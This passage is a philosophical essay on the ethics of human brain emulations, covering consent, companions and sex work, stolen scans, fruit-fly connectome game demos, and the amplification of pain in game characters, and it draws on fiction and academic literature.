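### How the company might defend itself

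OpenMind could defend the training by saying that Emma's life is good on balance and that she would never have existed without it. The couple who killed their nine-year-old son to buy a boat could have offered much the same defence. Even if the defence worked, it would cover only instances with good lives, and not those that OpenMind deleted while they were confused and frightened.

The company could try to improve the balance by giving Emma a great deal of pleasure, which Schwitzgebel calls "hedonic offsetting". Bradley and Saad compare this to free-range meat, where a farmer gives a cow a happy life before killing it. They doubt that many companies would bother, because most shoppers buy the cheaper meat. If an owner can change an emulation's settings, giving it pleasure might cost less than giving a cow pasture, so this prediction could be wrong.

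Their moral objection is better. Schwitzgebel points out that helping a colleague get a large pay rise doesn't entitle you to punch her in the nose, even if the rise did her more good than the punch does harm. People do accept pain for a benefit, as when they have an operation, but they choose it, and they usually can't get the benefit without the pain. OpenMind could give Emma the pleasure without the suffering. Pleasure for one person also can't compensate another for a harm, so a happy Emma on sale today doesn't compensate the emulations deleted in developing her. A classical utilitarian would accept the trade if nothing better were possible, but OpenMind would have to show that this was the case.

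Finally, OpenMind could argue that the alternatives are worse. If it treated Emma well, a less scrupulous rival might overtake it, an unsafe emulation might take power from humanity, or people might wait decades longer for cures. Bradley and Saad reply that people have often excused atrocities by pointing to benefits for their own group, and that if every company reasons this way about its rivals, the companies create the very race they use as an excuse.

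Bradley and Saad admit that this last reply isn't decisive, since a rival may really exist and one company's restraint may not stop it. Even then, the defence justifies only as much harm as it takes to prevent something worse. It might excuse testing a dangerous emulation that somebody was certainly going to build, but not withholding her pay or selling her to a dictator. And as the leading company, OpenMind has the best chance of slowing the race down.

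### *Lena*

OpenMind's customers would probably never hear about any of this and would read only about speed, reliability and price. qntm's *Lena*, a story written entirely as an encyclopedia article about a computer file, shows what such a description might be like.

The file, MMAcevedo, is a 2031 brain scan of Miguel Acevedo, a neurology graduate. It is the first human brain scan that runs without quickly crashing, and it becomes a standard image for research and work. Its copies have lived more than 152 billion subjective years in total. Late in life, Acevedo calls being scanned his greatest mistake and wants every copy deleted.

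The article's tone is calm. An instance "boots" in a cheerful mood, because Acevedo didn't know what would happen to emulations. Operators tell it that the year is 2033, since later dates make it ask difficult questions. They also tell it that Acevedo is alive and well, since it works badly if it learns that he is dead. On menial "workloads", the quality of its work drops after a few hundred hours, and then it rebels. "Red motivation" has only a limited effect. qntm never explains the term, but it is hard to read as anything except pain.

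Most engineering terms for running and measuring software are harmless when the program is a spreadsheet. Here, "workload" describes the task and leaves out the person doing it. "Cooperation" suggests agreement, although the operators get it by lying. Acevedo wakes up in a good mood, believes a lie about the date and works until he can't bear it, which the article describes as a limitation of the product. Somebody then wakes him again to start from the beginning.

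Caitlin Rosenthal's *Accounting for Slavery* (2018) describes how American planters rated enslaved people as fractions of a "prime hand" and recorded yearly changes in their value, much as a firm today might do for its machines. Those planters could see the people in their fields, whereas someone who rents an emulated accountant through a web page might see only the finished accounts.

The title refers to Lena Forsén, a model whose photograph became a standard test picture for image-processing software, as a reader explains in MetaFilter's *I am just a science fiction writer* (2022). Engineers used the photograph without her consent, and later against her explicit wishes.

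The discussion was about an essay in which qntm insists that *Lena* isn't about uploading. Many of the readers take it to be about how companies treat workers now. One wrote, "The uploading is far-fetched. The inhumanity is not." If that is right, the story does not predict what companies will do with emulations. But it does show how well the language works, since some of the readers admitted they had missed the parallel with living workers until qntm pointed it out.

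## Emulations as sexual partners and paid companions

Someone who pays for a companion usually wants a person to be there, whereas someone who rents an emulated accountant wants correct accounts and needn't care whether anyone enjoyed preparing them. Petersen (2016), in *Is it good for them too?*, a chapter on the welfare of sex robots, observes that people seek partners even though they could get physical pleasure more easily alone, and infers that they also want connection, even if it is an illusion. Eskens (2017), in *Is Sex With Robots Rape?*, cites a study in which 40.3% of 229 heterosexual men could imagine buying a sex robot within five years. Such robots offer only the illusion of connection, while an emulation might be a partner who actually feels something.

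A company that sells emulations as companions has reason to advertise that its emulations have feelings, and to adjust those feelings until the customer is satisfied. Most other owners can profit from an emulation without knowing whether it has experiences, and might prefer not to know.

Consent to sex also differs from consent to a job. An accountant who quits halfway through a contract may owe her client money, but anyone may stop having sex at any moment, and no earlier agreement can take that right away. If a companion can really refuse, buying one doesn't guarantee the buyer sex.

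### Four wrongs

A company that sells a copy of a 35-year-old nurse might commit any of four wrongs, which often occur together but can occur separately.

| Wrong | A case that involves only this wrong |
|---|---|
| Sex without valid consent | The nurse agreed to the scan and nobody has altered or deceived the copy, but the company will delete it if it refuses a customer |
| Affection produced by alteration | The company openly makes the copy love a lonely customer, who wants only conversation |
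| Deception of the companion | A customer who wants only conversation lets an unaltered copy believe that it is the living nurse, writing to a friend abroad |
| Sexual use of a copy whose original never agreed | The company stole the scan, but the copy knows this, could safely leave, and freely agrees to the work |

The company wrongs the copy in the first case, although the nurse signed a form. In the last case it wrongs the nurse, even if it does not wrong the copy.

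### Whether a companion could consent

Like consent to work, consent to sex requires knowledge of the relevant facts and freedom from undue pressure. Eskens also requires that the person be able to weigh what the act involves and express her agreement in words or by some other sign. A robot programmed to say yes has not consented, because it lacks the capacities needed for consent. If an owner made the nurse's copy nod by stimulating its simulated neurons, the nod would be no better evidence of consent than the robot's "yes".

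Eskens also holds that consent is all or nothing. Someone who falls just short of being able to consent hasn't partly consented, so an owner can't argue that a damaged copy of the nurse understands nearly enough. No consent could permit the sexual use of an emulation of a child or any emulation with a child's capacities.

Eskens asks why sex with today's robots isn't rape, even though they can't consent. She rejects the answer that robots are artificial, because sex with a person who has artificial limbs still requires their consent. She also rejects the answer that robots can't be harmed, because sex without consent can be seriously wrong even if it leaves the victim no worse off. An owner therefore can't excuse sex without consent by resetting the nurse's copy afterwards so that it remembers nothing. Eskens concludes that nobody needs a robot's consent because robots have no moral status,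 but that this would change if they became sentient.

In *Robot sex and consent* (2017), Frank and Nyholm ask whether a robot that could consent to sex is conceivable, possible and desirable. They find the case for "yes" initially more convincing on all three, at least for highly sophisticated robots. They think a robot could have enough free will to consent if it could compare its options, judge them by its own values and take a stance. They suggest that sex with a robot able to refuse would set a better example for sex between humans.

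A faithful emulation of an adult already has these abilities, so the only decision about the nurse's power to refuse is whether an owner may take it away from her copy. The main reason to want a companion that can refuse is now to protect the companion itself, rather than the example it sets for other people.

Nobody built the nurse to provide sex, so her copy can choose or refuse it unless somebody alters the copy or makes refusal too dangerous. The objection that a being built to provide sex can't choose it is serious for a robot whose only goal is to please its user.

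### What remains of the debate on sex robots

The anthropologist Kathleen Richardson proposed a campaign against sex robots in 2015. In *The Asymmetrical ‘Relationship’*, she criticizes David Levy for using prostitution as a model for sex with robots. She argues that in prostitution only the buyer counts as a subject, and the seller becomes a thing. The buyer can ignore the seller's feelings or imagine that she feels whatever he wants her to. Richardson fears that robots modelled on prostitution will reinforce this attitude towards women.

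In *Should we campaign against sex robots?*, Danaher, Earp and Sandberg reply that Richardson's picture of sex work is too negative and that her evidence about the effects of robots is too weak to justify a ban. They prefer regulation, and point to possible benefits for people who can't find partners and for couples with unequal sex drives. But they assume that sex robots are unlikely to be persons in the foreseeable future and so "cannot be moral victims". Sandberg also thinks we should treat emulations as if they could feel whatever their originals could, so by his own rule the assumption fails for the nurse's copy.

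| Argument about sex robots | If the robot is a sentient emulation |
|---|---|
| Nobody needs a robot's consent | Lapses, as Eskens expects |
| Robots could replace people forced into prostitution | Lapses if owners force the emulations instead |
| People could act out violent fantasies without a victim | Lapses, because there is a victim |
| Robots would give pleasure and company to people who lack them | The benefit remains, but it entitles nobody to an unwilling partner |
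| Using robots teaches men to treat women as things | Remains, and the user is now also treating the emulation as a thing |

A rule that is sensible for insentient machines could be terrible for emulations. Danaher and colleagues discuss a robot with a personality setting that makes it reluctant, which might teach users to ignore a refusal. They suggest that regulators could ban such settings and require every sex robot to give clear signs of consent. If a regulator applied that rule to the nurse's copy, the company would have to suppress every sign that the copy wanted to stop.

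Lawmakers would therefore have to decide what kind of thing they were regulating. In *Sex Lex Machina*, Suk Gersen (2019) suggests that the law could see sex with a robot as masturbation, an intimate relationship or contact without consent. The first view makes sense only if no other conscious being is involved.

Richardson's case is stronger if the machine can feel, though she opposes rights for machines. In *Sex Robot Matters* (Technology and Society, 2017), she rejects Aristotle's description of a slave as a living tool, partly because slaves, unlike tools, resisted. An unaltered emulation might well resist too. But resistance is a poor test of whether an altered emulation is a mere tool, since its owner could have removed the wish to resist.

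### *The Lifecycle of Software Objects*

In Ted Chiang's novella *The Lifecycle of Software Objects* (2010), a company wants to alter digital beings so that they love its customers. The main characters are digital beings called "digients", which a few devoted owners have raised from infancy over many years. Their virtual world is now almost empty, and the owners can't afford to move them to a newer one.

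Binary Desire, a maker of sex dolls, offers to pay for the right to sell copies of the digients. It would alter each copy to fall in love with a particular customer. This would take months, during which the company would repeatedly restore the copy to earlier states and try different adjustments until the attachment lasted. The contract forbids non-consensual use and keeps the limits on pain that the digients' first maker installed.

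Ana, who has raised a digient called Jax, calls this coercion because the digients would have no choice about what they enjoyed. The company's representative answers that humans don't choose their desires either, and that she herself didn't choose to become interested in kissing. She adds that some people's desires make them miserable for life, whereas each digient would be perfectly matched. Ana's better objection is that there would be no give and take, because a customer who can have his partner adjusted never has to accommodate it. She compares the plan to buying a mail-order bride and covering her with drug patches that produce affection.

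Marco, another digient, wants to accept. He argues that his maker designed him to like everything he likes now, so a new set of likes would be no worse. He says that editing a digient against its will would be wrong, but not if it agreed first. His owner, Derek, objects that Marco isn't ready to decide. Marco asks whether being ready means always agreeing with Derek.

Derek admits that a free being must be able to make choices that Derek considers mistakes. But he also remembers from college that someone can argue well without being mature. Ana thinks a digient should first have some experience of work and romantic relationships, and Marco has had neither. Derek eventually sells a copy of Marco anyway. He tells himself that Marco may understand his own nature better than Derek does, but he also wants to spare Ana from taking a job that requires her to wear one of the patches. Given such serious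 doubts about Marco's maturity, Derek should have refused. He also had too much to gain from the sale to be a good judge of whether Marco was ready.

An emulation of an adult, such as the nurse's copy, remembers jobs, love affairs and perhaps a marriage. It can therefore understand what the company is proposing, so its agreement could count where Marco's doesn't. But altering it would also destroy more, because its tastes grew out of the nurse's own life, whereas a manufacturer chose Marco's. If the nurse loves her husband, so does her copy, and the company would have to weaken that love or make the copy live with both the love and its new tastes.

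Petersen defends making robots that want to serve, and he thinks a sex robot could have a good life if it wanted this life from the start, perhaps enjoying things that would bore a human. But he again rules out brainwashing a mind that, like the nurse's copy, started with other desires. He also finds it "at least a bit shady" to design a robot that wants only one particular person and could never be happy with anyone else, which is very close to what Binary Desire is selling.

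Repeatedly restoring the nurse's copy makes matters worse. If the company tries ten adjustments for a month each, the copy lives through ten months with the customer and remembers only the last. In the other nine it doesn't fall in love with him, which is a very clear answer, and the company disregards it each time.

### Whether altered love is real

In an article on sex robots, the technology think tank IEET describes a common view that romantic love has to be mutual and that each partner must freely choose the other. Binary Desire might say that it meets the first condition, since the digient really would love the customer. It could add that nobody chooses whom to fall in love with, and that the digient couldn't tell the difference.

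Ordinary love can fade when the other person is cruel, which helps people leave. A company that sells lasting devotion has reason to keep an emulated companion's love from fading. The companion might then suffer and still want to stay. The customer would also lose something, because he couldn't learn from the companion's affection how he had treated it.

Chomanski considers the objection that love makes everyone vulnerable and people value it anyway. He replies that adults usually choose this vulnerability and can survive without their friends and lovers. The nurse's copy may not have chosen its owner or its dependence on him, and he can end its existence by switching off a server.

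As with the accountant, a temporary edit that the companion requests is easier to defend. An emulation and its partner might both want to revive a desire that has faded, and the emulation could ask for such an edit. But the partner who benefits shouldn't control the settings.

### Deceiving the companion

Instead of altering the nurse's copy, the company could deceive it. If the customer were given the face and voice of the nurse's husband, the copy might willingly have sex with him. But it would have consented to sex with her husband, not with a stranger. Under English law, courts must already conclude that a person didn't consent to sex if someone deliberately induced her to agree by impersonating somebody she knows personally.

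Some lies don't clearly invalidate consent to sex. A customer who exaggerates his income to a companion does something wrong, but few people would say he commits rape if they then have sex. A companion that doesn't know it is an emulation is mistaken about much more. It may think that it could leave, that the encounter is private and that it has a living body, so it is hard to see how it could know enough to consent.

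Deception can wrong a companion even when there is no sex. Suppose a widower starts an emulation of his late wife and tells it that it has been ill and must stay indoors. It may be happy, but it would make different decisions if it knew that his wife had died. Carers sometimes tell a woman with dementia that her dead husband is at work, to spare her from grieving again every morning over a truth she can't retain. The widower, by contrast, lies mostly for his own comfort, and the emulation could fully understand the truth.

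### Copies of people who never agreed

The closest present comparison to the sexual use of a stolen emulation is the sexual deepfake, which shows a real person in a sexual scene that never happened. In the United States, the Take It Down Act of 2025 bans publishing such images of identifiable people without their consent, subject to some conditions, and requires websites to remove an image within 48 hours of the victim's request. In the same year, Parliament made it a crime in England and Wales to create such an image of an adult without consent, even if no one publishes it.

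It is less obvious why creating a sexual deepfake is wrong if nobody else ever sees it. The philosopher Carl Öhman pointed out in 2020 that most people see nothing wrong with a private sexual fantasy about someone, and asked what makes a private deepfake different. His answer is that we have to look at the whole practice, which overwhelmingly targets women and helps keep them unequal. Adrienne de Ruiter argued in 2021 that the wrong is more personal, because a deepfake uses someone's face and voice, which are part of her identity, in ways she would object to.

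Both explanations apply to the nurse if somebody steals her scan. She also loses more privacy than the victim of a deepfake, because the copy knows her real secrets and fears and what she has told her husband, and a customer could ask about them.

The larger change is that the likeness itself can be harmed. A deepfake of a rape depicts a crime that didn't happen. *Robots rape and representation* (Sparrow, 2017) argues that even acting out a rape with an insentient robot can be wrong because of what it represents. If the nurse's copy is sentient, forcing sex on it is rape, not a representation of rape, and would be just as wrong if the copy had a different face and no customer knew whose mind it was.

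Deleting the nurse's copy might therefore kill the other victim, whereas removing a deepfake helps its victim and harms nobody. The nurse could reasonably demand that the thieves give up the scan file and that nobody start another instance. But the running copy may want to live, and she has no more right to have it killed than to have a twin killed.

The copy's freedom might also embarrass the nurse, for example if it escapes from the thieves and later chooses sex work under a new name. An identical twin is free to do the same, even if her sister hates being mistaken for her. The nurse could still object if the copy profited from her name or sold her secrets, and the thieves should keep none of the money they made from either of them.

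### Paid companionship by a free emulation

Suppose the nurse agreed to the scan, and her copy is unaltered, knows its situation and can move its file to another firm whenever it likes. It charges people to spend time with it. If it only talks to them, few people would object. Therapists and paid carers are often fond of their clients, and most people don't think the fee makes their kindness fraudulent.

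If an emulation sells sex, the dispute is mostly the same as the one about human sex work. Defenders say that adults may decide what to do with their own bodies. Danaher and colleagues cite research finding that only a minority of clients are violent and that regular clients and sex workers often respect each other. They add that customers in other trades also ignore workers' feelings, yet nobody proposes to ban massage or carpentry. Bans can also make the work more dangerous, because people who fear prosecution are less likely to report an assault.

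Richardson thinks this overlooks what buyers say about themselves, and quotes men who compare buying sex to renting a girlfriend or using a public toilet. She points to the violence and trafficking in the industry, and argues that decriminalisation has increased both prostitution and trafficking. She favours the Nordic model, which Sweden introduced in 1999. It punishes people who buy sex but not those who sell it, and offers them help to leave the industry. Danaher and colleagues reply that legalisation is sometimes associated with less mistreatment. Reliable figures on trafficking are scarce, so this part of the dispute is hard to settle.

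Some harms of human sex work wouldn't affect the copy. It couldn't become pregnant or catch a disease, and if it controlled its own virtual body, it could end a meeting instantly. But poverty might put more pressure on it to accept clients. If Hanson is right about wages, a free emulation would earn barely enough to keep running, and one that turned clients away might have to slow down or stop.

Both sides can use this fact. Richardson could say that someone who must please clients to go on existing isn't free. Danaher and colleagues draw on a distinction between being pressured to sell something and being under pressure and having the option to sell it. A ban helps in the first case, but in the second it removes an option and leaves the pressure, so an emulation short of running time would be worse off. Guaranteeing it enough running time to live on would do more good than a ban, since it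 could then refuse clients without risking its existence.

Some people would still object because they think buying sex is wrong even when the seller is well off and likes the work. That objection applies to human sex workers as much as to emulations. If a society lets human adults sell sex, it has no good reason to forbid an equally free emulation from doing so.

Copying calls for one extra rule. A popular companion might want to start ten copies of itself to see more clients. Each copy would remember deciding to do this, but any of them might feel differently once it was with a client. Every copy would therefore need the same right to refuse and leave, including the right to refuse the companion that started it.

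## Game characters that can feel, and amplified pain

A firm that rents out emulated accountants gains nothing from their pain unless the pain makes them work harder, and most people who buy an emulated companion want it to seem happy. In many games, though, the aim is to hurt the characters. Nobody worries much about this now, because almost everyone agrees the characters feel nothing. But human emulations used as characters might suffer, and the studio could decide how much.

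### Fly brains in video games

Nobody has put a human emulation into a game, but in September 2026 hobbyists did something loosely similar with flies. A map of the male fruit fly's nervous system appeared in scientific journals on 3 September, Live Science reported. Two days later Evan Sinclair Smith, a computer science student at Georgia Tech, showed a fly in *Minecraft* whose behaviour came from a model built on the map. It flew, groomed itself, looked for food and fled from danger. His post got tens of millions of views, according to Huxiu's *别笑，你的游戏水平真不如一只数字果蝇* ("Don't laugh, you really are worse at games than a digital fruit fly", 2026).

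*The Fruit Fly Brain That Woke Up in Minecraft* (Pinheiro, 2026) describes a *Minecraft* version of the fly brain whose wiring takes up roughly 23 megabytes, about the size of a few phone photographs. Everyone who installs it gets a copy.

Leong (2026) reported in *Google Mapped A Fruit Fly Brain* that within a week people had also connected the fly's wiring to *Doom*, *Super Mario 64* and the rhythm game *Beat Saber*. Others had it park a car or slice kebab meat. In the most controversial experiment that Huxiu describes, the AI researcher Nico Christie altered the circuits that the male fly uses in courtship.

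One version of *Doom* already included something like punishment. Its developer, Alex Wormuth, wrote in a post quoted by Gizmodo that whenever the player's character takes damage, the program stimulates two of the simulated fly's dopamine cells. In living flies, cells of this type help them learn to avoid a smell that came with an electric shock. Wormuth wanted to train the model, but a game designed to hurt its characters could use the same kind of connection.

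Some people found this disturbing. IFLScience's *YouTuber Uploads Digital Copy Of A Fly's Brain Into Minecraft* (2026) compared the *Minecraft* fly to episodes of *Black Mirror*, and a Reddit user suggested the fly was being tortured.

### Why the flies probably feel nothing

Mineault answered that "we have not uploaded flies, virtual fly brains are not conscious". He spends most of his post on how the models work, and says that most of the demonstrations whose code he could find barely depend on the fly's brain. The programmer who made the *Beat Saber* fly admitted that it had overlearned one song and couldn't play others. It also makes little use of what it sees. Other programmers put a flexible, trainable program on top of the wiring, or retrain the connections themselves. Training can then produce the behavior whatever the wiring is like. Similarly, in *The digital sphinx*, Brunton, Abe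 and colleagues (2026) got a worm's wiring to walk a fly's body.

*FlyJack*, a blackjack game with a fly as the player, is a good example because its developer lists what is real and what isn't. The game encodes the cards as smells, and a simulation of 138,639 neurons responds to them. But the simulation ran in advance, and each decision replays one of five stored runs. The connections between the neurons never change, and the only part that learned to play blackjack is a simple formula that turns the neurons' activity into "hit" or "stick". The fly's leg movements are animations.

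This shows that a fly model's success at a game is no evidence that it has a mind. The model could still feel something, since a brain could have experiences without controlling anything, as some paralysed patients do. A better reason to doubt this is that the models leave out much of a fly's brain, including most of its chemistry. Huxiu reports that Smith himself said he had neither uploaded a fly nor simulated a real fly's consciousness.

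It is also uncertain whether living flies feel anything. Suppose there is a 10% chance that they do and, if so, a one-in-a-thousand chance that such a crude model does too. The chance that the *Doom* fly feels its punishment is then one in 10,000, and swatting a real fly is a thousand times more likely to cause pain. The figures are invented, but anyone who worries about the *Doom* fly should probably worry first about real flies, such as those caught on flypaper.

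### Webb's objection

Webb (2026), in *A new prayer for the fruit fly connectome*, agrees that the fly models are unlikely to be sentient, yet the games still make him queasy. He decides the lack of respect is what bothers him, and gives two reasons why it matters. First, the wiring came from a living animal, and if people don't take that seriously with a fly, they may not do so with a cat or a human baby. Second, the models might be distant ancestors of software that does feel, perhaps because somebody builds a future AI around an insect's wiring. Webb admits this second idea is highly speculative.

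He doesn't want anyone to stop. He eats meat and destroys ants' nests, and he thinks progress involves trade-offs and that the fly is an easy one. But he would like people to start practising respect and gratitude in small ways, as he tries to when he eats meat. He also notes that Nintendo has more rights over Mario than the fly has over its own brain, so anyone who wants to run the *Super Mario 64* fly must supply their own copy of the game.

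In *A new prayer for the fruit fly connectome*, a short response to Webb's post of the same title, Downes (2026) asks readers to suppose that the wiring came from their cat, then their nephew, then themselves.

Webb gives no evidence that people who joke about fly brains will later be careless with cats. Biologists kill flies by the thousand and presumably treat their pets no worse than anyone else does. But his worry about habits has some merit. When somebody eventually maps a cat's brain, programmers will already have tools for putting it into *Doom*, and very few of them will have practiced asking whether they should.

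### The two parts of pain

Suppose a game studio scans an actor and casts the emulation as a palace guard in a fantasy game, where players can stab or burn him. The studio would have to decide how much his wounds should hurt.

Pain has at least two parts, a sensory part that includes its strength and location, and its unpleasantness. The two usually rise and fall together, as *Pain and the emotional brain* notes, but not always. People with pain asymbolia, a rare condition that often follows damage to the insula, a brain region, can tell that a pinprick is painful but don't seem to mind it. Some smile or laugh when a doctor pricks them.

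Surgery can have a similar effect. *Pavlovian fear memory induced by activation in the anterior cingulate cortex* cites early operations on the anterior cingulate cortex, a region deep in the groove between the brain's two halves. Afterwards, patients could still tell where a pain was and how strong it was, but found it less unpleasant.

In *Pain affect encoded in human anterior cingulate but not somatosensory cortex* (1997), Pierre Rainville and his colleagues used hypnosis to change only the unpleasantness of pain. According to Miltner, Franz and Naumann's *Neuroscientific results of experimental studies on the control of acute pain* (2024), the participants were eight people who were very easy to hypnotise. Each put a hand in painfully hot water while a scanner measured their brain activity. Under hypnosis, the researchers told them that the pain was more or less unpleasant than usual.

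The volunteers' ratings of unpleasantness changed as suggested, but their ratings of the pain's strength didn't. Activity in the anterior cingulate also changed, while activity in the primary somatosensory cortex, which helps register the strength and location of a sensation, stayed the same. The sample was small, with only eight unusually suggestible people, and a scan alone can't show that a region causes a feeling. Together with the operations, though, the experiment makes it likely that altering the anterior cingulate would change how unpleasant a pain is.

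Price (2000), in *Psychological and neural mechanisms of the affective dimension of pain*, says this dimension also includes people's emotions about what a pain means for their future. For example, a stitch in the side is much worse for someone who thinks it is a heart attack.

Pain doesn't require an injury. *Hypnoanalgesia and the study of pain experience* describes an experiment in which hypnotic suggestion alone caused pain, and the brain's pain regions were more active than when people only imagined the pain. A studio might therefore be able to make the guard feel a burn without simulating any damage to his skin.

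### Turning pain up

Amplified pain is stronger than the pain the original person would have felt from the same cause, because somebody has changed the emulation's settings. Some people have a natural version of it. Nerve cells that detect damage contain a channel called Nav1.7, which lets sodium into the cell and helps it fire. In people with inherited erythromelalgia, a mutation makes the channel open too easily, so mild warmth or a short walk can cause burning pain in the feet and hands. Other mutations stop the channel working. People who inherit two copies of the gene with such mutations feel no pain, and many injure themselves badly without noticing.

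The Nav1.7 mutations act on the nerves that carry pain signals to the brain. Rainville's suggestions changed how unpleasant the pain was without making it stronger. A studio could try either method, or others, on the guard.

| What the studio changes | Comparison in humans | Effect on the guard |
|---|---|---|
| His damage sensors fire more easily | Erythromelalgia | A warm room burns his feet |
| His brain produces more unpleasantness | Rainville's suggestions | The same wound is no stronger but harder to bear |
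| His brain can no longer dampen pain | The reverse of what happens to soldiers who barely feel a wound during a battle | A stabbing hurts fully from the first moment |
| He believes every wound is fatal | Mistaking a stitch for a heart attack | A scratch terrifies him |

The last change needs no access to his neurons, since the studio only has to lie to him.

In *Brain Responses to Hypnotic Verbal Suggestions Predict Pain Modulation*, hypnotic suggestions changed people's pain in proportion to how suggestible they were. Someone who could edit the guard's neurons directly wouldn't need his cooperation. But as with edits that make a mind willing to work, the studio would probably have to find the right setting by trial and error, so the guard might suffer a great deal before the game went on sale.

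### Would doubling a setting double the pain?

Moving a "pain" slider in the studio's software from 1 to 2 wouldn't necessarily make the guard suffer twice as much.

Even a very simple neuron doesn't respond in proportion to its input. A neuron in the fly model fires at 7 millivolts above its resting level and then pauses for 2.2 milliseconds. If a steady input pushes the voltage towards a level g millivolts above rest, the neuron needs 20 × ln(g ÷ (g − 7)) milliseconds to reach the threshold, as long as g is more than 7. So it fires this often:

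firings per second = 1,000 ÷ (2.2 + 20 × ln(g ÷ (g − 7)))

| Input g, in millivolts | Firings per second |
|---|---|
| 4 | 0 |
| 8 | 23 |
| 16 | 73 |
| 32 | 140 |
| 64 | 221 |

Doubling the input from 4 to 8 millivolts makes a silent neuron start firing. Doubling it again to 16 more than triples the firing rate, but going from 32 to 64 raises the rate by only about 60%. The neuron can't fire more than about 455 times a second, however strong the input, because it has to pause after each firing.

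Human reports of pain aren't proportional to the stimulus either. In the mid-twentieth century, the psychologist S. S. Stevens asked people to assign numbers to the strength of sensations. For electric shocks, the numbers rose roughly as the current to the power of 3.5, so doubling the current made a shock feel about 11 times as strong. For brightness, the power was about a third, so doubling the light made it seem only about 26% brighter. Later experiments found lower powers for shocks. It is also unclear whether someone who rates one pain 20 and another 10 means that the first is twice as bad.

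It is harder to say whether pain has an upper limit. A patient who rates their pain 10, the top of a hospital's scale, may later feel worse pain. But living brains do have some limits, since neurons can fire only so fast and a person in extreme pain may faint.

An emulation's owner could remove some of those limits. Halving the pause in the fly model would double the highest firing rate to about 909 a second, and the studio could stop the guard from fainting. But a brain pushed far beyond its normal range might have a seizure instead of feeling more pain, and people often lose consciousness during seizures. The argument that a faithful emulation feels what its original would feel doesn't apply here, because no original ever had such settings. Nobody knows whether pain can be far worse than the worst humans have felt, and there is no decent reason to find out by experiment.

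The studio could do great harm without amplifying pain beyond the human range. If it made a graze hurt as much as a broken leg, the guard would be in agony several times an hour.

### A million players

The total amount of pain in a popular game could be enormous. Suppose a game has a million players, each playing for two hours a day with five characters who can feel, and each character spends a tenth of that time in pain:

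1,000,000 players × 5 characters × 2 hours × 0.1 = 1,000,000 hours of pain a day

That is about 114 years of pain every day, or more than 41,000 years every year. If the studio made the pain twice as bad, each day would be as bad as two days at the normal setting.

The characters may not be sentient, so the expected amount of pain is the total multiplied by the probability that they are. At 1%, that is 10,000 hours a day, which is still more than a year. At one in a million, it is one hour a day, less than some individual patients endure. As with the firm's 1,000 damaged accountants, a 1% probability most likely means a 99% chance of no pain and a 1% chance of 114 years of it every day.

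Suffering other than pain also counts. Ziesche and Yampolskiy (2019), in *Do No Harm Policy for Minds in Other Substrates*, point out that a player may hurt characters on purpose or without realising it, and that characters may also suffer when no player is involved, for example from boredom or because they hurt one another. If the studio left its five million characters running during the 22 hours a day when nobody was playing with them, they would spend a combined 110 million hours, or about 12,500 years, waiting each day. Pausing them would avoid this and save electricity.

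No studio could soon afford human characters on this scale. At the earlier low estimate of $4,000 per hour of subjective time, ten million hours of play a day would cost $40 billion. The hourly cost would have to fall 40,000-fold, to ten cents, before the characters cost each player a dollar a day. Simpler emulations, perhaps of small animals or parts of a brain, will be affordable much earlier, but it is hardest to tell whether these are suffering.

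### Do simple characters count?

In "Do Video-Game Characters Matter Morally?", Brian Tomasik, who writes about suffering in animals and possible digital minds, argues that even the characters in today's games may matter slightly. He thinks they differ from animals in degree and not in kind, because both are agents built out of many simple physical operations, though animals think and feel in far more complex ways. So someone who cares a lot about animals might care a tiny bit about the more elaborate game characters. Tomasik doesn't rank them among today's most important moral problems, but he expects them to matter more as they become more numerous and sophisticated.

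In many games, a character's health number does nothing until it reaches zero, whereas a brain uses signals of damage to change what the animal wants, remembers and pays attention to. Most people would say that a character whose health drops from 100 to 90 has only lost a number. Tomasik could reply that a neuron's voltage is only a number too, but he thinks moral weight depends on the kind of complexity found in the brain's response to damage. If he is right, a simple enemy in *Doom* might have so little moral weight that even a billion of them would matter less than one mouse.

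His view can also be hard to act on. Ziesche and Yampolskiy quote him as saying that suffering in simple computational processes seems impossible to eliminate "unless you dispense with computation altogether". If so, a spreadsheet raises the same problem as a game, and a studio needs to know how much worse it is to use one kind of character than another. Nobody can measure this yet. The comparison is easier for a faithful emulation of an actor, because the emulation would matter as much as the actor does.

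### Players who want the pain to be real

Two episodes of *Black Mirror* from 2017 are about people who want their victims to feel what is done to them. In *USS Callister*, Robert Daly, a games programmer whose colleagues don't respect him, makes digital copies of them from their DNA and traps them in a private version of his company's game. They have to play the admiring crew of his spaceship. When a new copy refuses, he removes her mouth and nose, and she suffocates without dying until she gives in. He controls another man by threatening a copy of the man's young son. DNA doesn't contain memories, so Daly's way of making the copies couldn't work, but what he does to them would be possible with emulations.

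Ordinary game characters would have obeyed Daly without threats. He wants the copies because they know who he is and hate obeying him, so even a convincing imitation would be useless to him if he knew it was an imitation.

In *Black Museum*, a museum owner profits from the same desire. A man on death row signs over the rights to his digital self in exchange for money for his family. After his execution, the owner lets visitors pull a lever to electrocute the copy, which feels the pain. Each visitor takes home a souvenir containing another copy of him, stuck forever in the moment of agony. When protests drive ordinary visitors away, the owner relies on sadists who pay extra.

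The prisoner's signature can't excuse what happens to his copies. Copying also lets cruelty continue unattended. A human torturer has to be present and eventually gets tired, but if a visitor puts his souvenir in a drawer and forgets about it, somebody stays in agony until the battery runs out.

To make cruelty harder, Ziesche and Yampolskiy suggest that people who live as uploads in virtual worlds should have to sense some of the suffering of any character they deal with, and stop when it passes a threshold. If they carried on, the system could take over and stop them. This might work well for someone who hurts characters by accident. Ziesche and Yampolskiy admit that sadomasochists are a problem, and that a player could get round the rule by making characters hurt one another while he watched. The first problem also appears in *Black Museum*, where a doctor with an implant that lets him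 feel his patients' pain comes to enjoy it so much that he tortures a stranger to get more.

### Pain that nobody feels

A much simpler solution is to have characters scream without feeling pain, as film actors do. A staged stabbing can horrify an audience even though nobody is hurt, and players already find it satisfying to defeat characters who feel nothing. If a player can't tell whether the guard is suffering, the suffering adds nothing to the game, except for a player like Daly who wants a real victim, and that wish is no reason to provide one.

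A studio might find scripted characters dull and want an emulated guard who could beg, bargain, hold a grudge or invent an excuse that no writer had thought of. That may be a reason to use an emulation, but it isn't a reason to hurt him. Because he is a copy of an actor, the studio could tell him that a sword has hit his left arm and let him act out his response. It could also try to give him something like asymbolia, so that he knew where the wound was and how bad it was but didn't mind. Either way, he would still need to agree to the job and be able to leave it, and the studio would have to check that he wasn't frightened or humiliated.

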